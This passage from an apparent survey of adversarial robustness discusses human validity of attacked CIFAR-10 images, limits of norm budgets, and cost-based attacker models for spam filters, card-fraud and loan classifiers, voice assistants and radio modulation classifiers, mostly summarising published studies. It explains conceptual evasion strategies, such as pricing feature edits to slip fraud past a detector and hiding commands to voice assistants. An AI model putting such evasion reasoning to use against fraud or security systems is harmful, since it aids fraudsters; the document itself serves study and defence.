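The human estimate assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. People saw only the other 2,629 images, which they labelled with an average accuracy of about 64%. They also mislabelled some of the unattacked versions, but their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked ones. The attack therefore accounts for only about six of the 9.5 percentage points between the estimate and a perfect score.

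Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy should be compared with a ceiling of about 90% instead of 100%. They also fitted curves to the results of training networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and these curves level off near 90% too. They take the agreement as support for the ceiling, but the support is weak because one figure comes from three raters on the team and the other from extrapolating far beyond any network yet trained. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best network.

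The ceiling applies only to networks that label images as people do. The benchmark counts the original label as correct, so a network could score above 90% by keeping that label on images that now show something else, as the certified MNIST network did. A score of 95% would therefore be a reason to compare the network's labels with people's, and might not be an improvement.

The ceiling also doesn't explain most of the errors that current networks make. Of the 2,629 images the network got wrong, 1,902 (72%) were still valid, so people could generally see the right answer.

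The exact number of invalid images also depends on the network under attack, because AutoAttack searched for perturbations that fool that network and changed people's answers only as a side effect. A search designed to mislead people within 8/255 might find more than 727 invalid images, which would lower the accuracy ceiling for any network that classifies images as people do.

### Low-norm changes that redirect people

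Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) studied the effect on people, using larger ImageNet photographs. As Bartoldson and colleagues describe the work, perturbations with a small L2 norm, which researchers often assume people will hardly notice, could make people choose the wrong category. People were easier to mislead when the attacker built the perturbation on an adversarially trained network, and extra viewing time did not always help them choose correctly.

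An earlier experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in 2018 used networks without adversarial training, and its images misled people only when they had little time to look. Borji points out that the effect was small and that some follow-up studies contradicted it. The difference between the two experiments is plausible because an ordinary network responds to patterns that mean nothing to people, so an attack can succeed without adding anything recognisable. Adversarial training makes the network ignore many of those patterns, so an attacker has to add something closer to the features of another class.

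As networks become more robust, the attacks that still fool them are more likely to fool people as well. This is a problem for benchmarks, because a fixed perturbation budget that preserved the true labels in attacks on weak networks may not preserve them in attacks on strong ones.

The CIFAR-10 images that misled both the network and the raters independently support Gaziv and colleagues' result, though they come from a small study that used a different norm. Reznik and colleagues cite other work showing that images designed to control adversarially trained networks also affected responses in the visual cortex of monkeys. This evidence is related but does not repeat the experiment on human categories.

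### Robust networks and human categories in 2026

Robust networks and people may not divide images into classes in similar ways, even if attacks on those networks can mislead people. Reznik and colleagues designed images to make pairs of robust networks disagree, and each network matched people's choices only about half the time. Ambiguous images do not explain this result. The four networks agreed with people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time on images that all ten viewers classified the same way, and 48.0% to 52.6% of the time when viewers said they were certain.

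The method selected images on which two networks made different predictions, but this did not make the outcome inevitable. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network's agreement with the simulated people was at least 85.5%, even on images designed to target it. Among 17 other robust networks, higher robust accuracy was not associated with significantly better agreement.

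Reznik and colleagues used images from an image generator, not slightly altered photographs. Adversarial training controls a network's outputs only near its training images, so it doesn't directly control them for images this far away. A network can therefore respond to some of the same small changes to a photograph as people do and still have different class boundaries from theirs.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* reverses the usual attack. It makes the perturbation larger than a chosen L2 norm while keeping the network's correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the network stayed correct with nearly full confidence as the images dissolved into coloured noise. People's accuracy fell:

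| Minimum L2 norm | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| "Cannot tell" | 7% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 83% |

It was just as easy to make an adversarially trained network keep the original label. The human figures come from five people, with only 12 judgments at the largest norm. The network's perfect score is less surprising because the attack adjusts each image to preserve the network's answer, and the study kept only images on which the attack succeeded.

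These perturbations are up to 32 times the usual L2 budget of 0.5, and people did no worse at an L2 norm of 2.5 than on clean images. The experiment is therefore evidence that networks accept images people cannot recognize, but not that small perturbations change what an image shows. It also differs from an invariance attack, in which people see a different object.

A geometric account by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, concerns the whole set of images that a network accepts as, say, a cat. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was at least 90% confident that it was a cat. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, using

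(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance along direction j. The result is k if the samples vary equally in k directions.

The set of images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while the set of real photographs of one class had about 10. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential because volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension. A grid with ten points in each direction has 10¹⁰ points in ten dimensions and 10³⁰⁶⁰ in 3,060. If the set of images classified as "cat" extends in almost every direction, a picture of a dog is likely to be close to it, and a small perturbation can move the picture into the set.

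Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, down to about 250 dimensions for the most robust. A few samples from the lowest-dimensional classes of those networks looked recognisably like dogs or horses, while samples from the other sets looked like noise. This pattern is consistent with high dimension causing the vulnerability but does not establish it, since adversarial training could change both.

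The comparison with people is less certain, because Salvatore and colleagues used photographs in the dataset to estimate which images people would accept. People also recognise cats in drawings and in noisy or oddly coloured pictures, so the set of images they would call a cat is larger than the set of cat photographs. The noise samples leave little doubt that networks accept far more images than people do, but measuring the gap would require asking people about a much wider range of images.

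### Smaller radii and separate radii

The forced error disappears if the budget is smaller than ε*(x), so a defender of norms can reply that the radius was too large. This reply is logically correct. The fact that a ball of radius 0.4 on MNIST contains readable digits of another class doesn't force anyone to abandon norm balls.

If the whole dataset shares a single radius, however, the most fragile image limits how large it can be. Suppose four images have ε* values of 6/255, 20/255, 30/255 and 40/255. The shared radius must stay below 6/255, so the benchmark doesn't test the fourth image against changes between 6/255 and 40/255, even though they preserve its label. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than other pairs, and concluded that a consistent radius may be difficult to set.

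Using a separate radius for each image avoids that loss but makes scores harder to compare. Shrinking a radius can only raise a network's measured robustness. In the CIFAR-100 results given earlier, the same training method scored more than twice as high at 8/255 as at 16/255. Two benchmarks can therefore give different scores just because their radii differ, and a network may look better because someone reduced the radii on the images it tended to misclassify.

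Finding ε*(x) also requires a search. The size of any change that makes people relabel the image is an upper limit on ε*(x). Failing to find such a change gives no lower limit, because a better search might succeed. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests at 0.4, for example, the automatic search changed the label of 37% of its digits, while a person with an image editor changed 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose that, under some distance, every image is closer to the other images of its class than to any image outside it. Then one stored example per class is enough to label every image, because the nearest example always has the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives such a distance, with 0 for two images of the same class and 1 otherwise.

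This result rules out an easy replacement for norms, but it is less of a problem for the proposal for separate radii. A safe radius for one test image requires only a cautious lower estimate of ε*(x), not a distance that works for every pair of images. But a cautious estimate may be so small that it excludes most of the attacks worth testing.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images and keeping the radius, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This requires people to inspect the attacked images, which differ for each network. It also favours the network being tested, because the raters checked only its failures. If an attack changed what an image shows and the network still gave the original label, the image would still count as a success.

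Training within a safe radius may not prevent the fault from appearing further out. Tramèr and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people on the relabelled digits less often than ordinary networks did, although those digits had changed by 0.3 or more. The networks had learned to ignore changes well beyond their training radius, which the training objective did not require. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

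## What a perturbation costs the attacker

The spammer described earlier, who rewrites a blocked message to get it past a filter, pays for each edit with some of the message's effect. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turn this into a formula that starts from the email with the best possible sales pitch. If δ is the difference between the email the spammer sends and the ideal one, its cost is

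a = Σ aᵢ |δᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The spammer wants the cheapest email that the filter lets through.

Suppose each feature records whether a word is present, and the filter adds up a weight for every word it finds. It blocks any message that scores above 4, and the ideal message scores 8:

| Word | Weight in the filter | Price of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Trimorel (the product) | 3 | 10 |
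| free | 2 | 1 |
| cheap | 2 | 1 |
| today | 1 | 1 |

Removing "Trimorel" and "today" lowers the score to 4, as does removing "free" and "cheap", and either edit gets the advertisement through. Both edits have an L0 norm of 2 and an L2 norm of 1.41. The first has a cost of 11 and leaves the reader without the name of the product, while the second has a cost of 2 and still tells the reader what to buy.

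The cost of changing each feature also affects which attack is best. Lowd and Meek show that when features can take any value and the filter is a weighted sum, the spammer needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost per unit of change. Suppose the score has to fall by 6. A feature with weight 3 and a cost of 6 per unit must move by 2, which costs 12. A feature with weight 2 and a cost of 1 per unit must move by 3, which costs only 3 even though the perturbation has a larger norm.

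If each change has a cost of 1, the total cost is the L1 norm. When the features record only whether each word is present, this is the number of words added or removed. Lowd and Meek use equal costs partly because they are easier to analyse. A spammer who doesn't know the filter's weights can start from a message that the filter accepts and repeatedly undo an unnecessary change or replace two changes with one. When neither step is possible, the total cost is less than twice the minimum. The proof of this bound doesn't cover unequal costs.

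Lowd and Meek's experiment also counted every word change equally, so it measures how many words a spammer has to change, but not how much of the sales pitch survives. They trained spam filters with over 250,000 features on 500,000 Hotmail messages, and report that attackers who knew only part of the vocabulary did almost as well as those who knew all of it.

Even with well-chosen word weights, a sum can mismeasure the damage. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" counts as two changes but hardly affects the message. Deleting either the phone number or the web address does little harm, but deleting both leaves no way to order. The formula cannot represent either case because it gives each word a fixed weight.

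### Attackers who need to hide a change

The recipient of a spam email never sees the ideal version, so the spammer has no reason to make the two look alike. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked how many real attackers do have such a reason. They divided attackers into five groups by the inputs they can use, and looked for a realistic example of each:

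| What the input must be | Example |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from a given original | None that they found compelling |
| A version of a given original with the same content | A pirated stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that would not arouse suspicion | A disguised face that has to pass a camera and security guards |
| Anything that delivers a payload | Spam or malware |
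| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People watching pirated video want the attack to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border. Guards would stop an intruder in an obvious mask, but they don't know what the intruder normally looks like. A spammer can draw an image from scratch, so there is no original to subtract and the perturbation δ is undefined.

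Gilmer and colleagues also examined the examples that papers on norm-limited attacks often use as motivation. In the best known, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every network. In another example, a driver alters a number plate to fool a traffic camera. A person may review the photograph if the camera misreads the plate, so the driver would do better with a spray that makes the plate unreadable to people as well.

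Many attackers benefit from being harder to notice, because they can deny the attack more easily or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change may still make a visible one. Visibility is then a drawback that the attacker weighs against others, whereas a norm budget makes it a fixed limit.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network that had been the most successful at resisting L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. They altered only background pixels more than two steps from a bright stroke. The digits were still legible, but the network got none of them right. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It took a median of six attempts before the network made a mistake.

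The simplest attack in the paper is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images, unchanged, until the network gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as adversarial training usually does, makes this attack easier.

### Norms as a study of generalisation

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of this argument and said so in the text. He argues that the number of errors a network makes usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other networks. A single gradient step finds an error on most undefended networks almost every time, while the test set attack depends on luck.

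In his view, the right trade-off depends on how often an attacker is present. Suppose a defence loses L percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains G points on attacked ones. It is worth using if attacks make up more than L/(L + G) of all inputs. If L is 7.6, the average loss Bunzel found on CIFAR-10, and G is 50, the break-even share is 13%. In the paper's comparison of real networks, one defence breaks even at 7.1%, assuming that attackers stay within the norm budget and use a particular ten-step attack. A stronger attack would reduce G and raise the break-even share.

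Goodfellow's other reply is that research on small norms can be useful without a security purpose, because it may reveal how networks fail and how to improve them. This is close to the original reason for using norm budgets. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant these budgets as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, because nobody has to label the altered images, and hoped that its solutions would also work on harder problems.

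This is the best defence of norms against the objection that attackers don't need invisible changes, because it doesn't depend on how attackers behave, though changes within the norm ball must still preserve labels. There is less support for the hope that solutions would generalise. Gilmer and colleagues say that the most successful methods train directly on the norm and seem not to help against other kinds of change. Examples include the background attack on MNIST and the rotations and translations that Engstrom and colleagues tried.

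The search for attackers who need indistinguishable changes is weaker evidence, since failing to find an example in 2018 does not prove that none exists. Some later uses of perturbations come closer to needing such changes. People who protect their portraits from face-swapping software want the pictures to look good, and the hidden marking on a phone screen fails if the user notices it. But the portrait's viewers and the phone's user have no unaltered version to compare, so the image must look unsuspicious but need not be indistinguishable from the original.

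### Prices and profits

Fraud detectors and credit-scoring systems use tabular data, in which each record is a row of unlike features such as an amount, a type of device and a type of payment card. A norm is hard to interpret here. Nobody can say whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a larger change than adding a dollar to a payment. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace the norm with the attacker's expenses and also count what the attack earns. The attacker's profit, which they call utility, is

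u = g − Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′),

where g is the gain from a successful attack and cᵢ is the price of changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′. Raising a value can have a different price from lowering it. The attacker goes ahead only if the profit is at least τ. When the edits don't affect the gain, every input has its own budget, g − τ.

One of their three datasets has about 600,000 card transactions, some of them fraudulent. They assume that a fraudster can change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20, and gains the transaction amount. Changing only the card type alters fewer features than changing both the device type and the email domain, but it costs 67 times as much ($20 instead of $0.30). On a $15 transaction, changing the device type and email domain would earn the fraudster $14.70, while changing the card type would lose $5.

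Their attack changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that moves the classifier's score furthest per dollar. Its median cost matched that of the cheapest possible attack, although a few attacks cost over 100 times the minimum. Averaged over three types of classifier, it succeeded on 45.3% of transactions with a budget of $10 and 56.6% with $30. An attacker with $10 can't afford to change the card, so every success at that budget cost at most $0.30. About four fifths of the successes at $30 could therefore have been achieved for less than a dollar.

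A second dataset contains about 3,400 Twitter accounts, and the classifier has to identify the bots. The attack succeeded on 80.2% of accounts with a budget of $1,000, but on only 21.6% when it had to at least break even. The second figure depends on how much a bot is worth to its owner, which Kireev and colleagues represent by its number of followers.

The third dataset covers about 300,000 loan applicants, and some of its prices depend on the starting value. An applicant can raise a credit score by paying someone with excellent credit to share an account. In the model, each such deal halves the distance to a perfect score of 1 and costs $10,000, so the price of moving from x to x′ is

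10,000 × log₂[(1 − x) / (1 − x′)].

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

Average profits on this dataset were high, between $400,000 and $600,000, because Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as the attacker's gain. This is reasonable for a fraudster who will never repay, but an applicant who intends to repay gains much less. With a gain this large, most of the prices hardly affect the profit.

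The simplest defence is to ignore every feature that the attacker can change, which makes the classifier immune to the assumed attacks. The loss of accuracy varies widely:

| Dataset | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without the features an attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Card transactions | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Loan applications | 68.0% | 55.6% |

For the Twitter accounts, this defence loses so little accuracy that Kireev and colleagues tested no other. For the other two datasets, they tried adversarial training with the same dollar budget for every record and with a budget based on each record's gain. On the loan data, the uniform budget did little to stop attackers who wanted a profit, and in one setting it increased their profit. The gain-based budget reduced their profit. Against attackers who had a fixed amount to spend, neither method was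 clearly better. This is good evidence for including the gain when attacks differ greatly in value, at least if the defender roughly knows those values.

The researchers estimated the prices themselves, basing some on darknet markets. A defender does not need exact prices, because a classifier that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands attackers with higher ones. But underestimating the prices can reduce the classifier's accuracy. A budget of $30 covers all three changes to a card transaction, which total $20.30. Training against that budget reduced accuracy so much that dropping the three features would have been better.

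### Frequency costs in sound and radio

Hearing has thresholds similar to the visual ones described earlier. The hearing threshold is the quietest level at which a listener can detect a tone in silence, and it is lowest at a few thousand hertz. A loud sound raises the threshold for nearby frequencies while it lasts and for a moment afterwards, which is called auditory masking.

Suppose a voice in a recording raises the hearing threshold to 40 decibels at 1,100 hertz but leaves it at 10 decibels at 6,000 hertz. An added 30-decibel tone is 10 decibels too quiet to hear at 1,100 hertz but 20 decibels above the threshold at 6,000 hertz. The two tones have the same energy, so they have the same L2 norm. A measure of audibility has to compare each part of the perturbation with the threshold that the original recording creates at that frequency and moment.

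An attacker may not need an inaudible change. Gilmer and colleagues discuss attacks that might make a voice assistant unlock a door or order goods. Carlini and colleagues had already made commands that devices act on but people hear as unintelligible noise, and later work hid commands in clips that were 99% similar to the originals. Either kind might go unnoticed, depending on the room and who is in it. If nobody is at home, the attacker can speak the command normally. If someone is listening and the assistant answers aloud, the answer reveals the attack, however well hidden the command was. A manufacturer can therefore make the attack riskier by having the device announce each command, without changing the speech recogniser.

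In radio, the observer may be a filter. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, study a sender who adds a perturbation to a transmission so that an eavesdropper's neural network misidentifies its modulation, the scheme by which the radio wave carries data. Engineers usually state the strength of such a perturbation in decibels relative to the signal:

PSR = 10 log₁₀(P_δ / P_S),

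where P_δ and P_S are the power of the perturbation and of the signal. At −20 decibels, the perturbation has 1% of the signal's power. But an eavesdropper normally filters out everything beyond the signal's own frequency band before classifying it. Wen and colleagues therefore measure both powers after the filter H:

NB-PSR = 10 log₁₀(P_H(δ) / P_H(S)).

They tested five attacks at −20 decibels on simulated signals with 26 types of modulation. Their own attack, DC-PGD, passes the gradient through the filter at every step, then confines the perturbation to the parts of the signal that most influence the classifier. The fooling rate is the share of correctly classified signals whose label changes. The last column is calculated from the published drop in the ratio, assuming that the filter lets nearly all of the original signal through.

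| Attack | Fooling rate before the filter | Fooling rate after the filter | Perturbation energy that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.9% | 41.1% | 69% |
| PGD | 97.7% | 44.6% | 73% |
| C&W | 97.0% | 45.3% | 75% |
| MPA (minimal power) | 92.6% | 44.1% | 71% |
| DC-PGD | 92.8% | 90.2% | 94% |

The filter passes 135 of the 200 kilohertz, so white noise would keep 67.5% of its energy. The first four attacks are only slightly more concentrated in the signal's band than white noise. DC-PGD keeps about 94% of its energy, and its fooling rate stayed between 87.9% and 90.2% with four types of filter at three bandwidths. It probably loses the other 6% because its steps use only the sign of the filtered gradient, and taking the sign spreads energy into other frequencies, as it does in images.

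Energy only partly explains these results. The filter removed about a quarter of PGD's energy but more than half of its successes. The part of the perturbation outside the band probably contributed much of the attack's effect, and the part that remained was not designed to succeed alone. The ratio is therefore a good measure of how much of a perturbation reaches the classifier, but a poor predictor of whether the attack will succeed.

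Wen and colleagues also treat a higher ratio as better concealment. This is reasonable if only the eavesdropper's filter matters, but the intended receiver uses the same band and can't filter out the perturbation either, so the protection may cause transmission errors. Wen and colleagues limit the perturbation's power for this reason, but do not measure the receiver's error rate.

The arrangement of a change matters in other recordings too. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the L-infinity norm to limit how much they change data such as heart traces. Within that limit they reshape short connected stretches, because small changes scattered over the whole trace would disrupt the explanation that accompanies the classifier's answer.

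### What can be computed from δ alone

Some of these quantities require only a subtraction, while others require information that neither file contains:

| Quantity | What an evaluator needs besides δ |
|---|---|
| Number of changed values, norms, band energy | Nothing |
| Energy that survives a filter | The filter |
| Visibility or audibility | The original, the viewing or listening conditions, and measurements of what people detect |
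| Surviving content | The original, the attacker's purpose, and people to judge the result |
| Expense | The original and a price for each edit |
| Profit | All the expenses, the gain, and the chance of being caught |

The last row offers a way to give visibility a price. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from detection from the attacker's gain. If a detected attack earns nothing and q is the chance of detection, the expected profit is

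(1 − q)g − c.

Suppose a crude change costs $0.30 and an inspector catches it 30% of the time, while a well-hidden one costs $200 and the inspector catches it 2% of the time.

| Gain if the attack succeeds | Expected profit from the crude change | Expected profit from the hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $139.70 | −$4 |
| $2,000 | $1,399.70 | $1,760 |

The hidden change is the better choice only when the gain is above about $713. A fine for being caught would lower that threshold, because detection would cost the attacker more. To estimate q, an evaluator would need a viewing study that matches the inspector's situation.
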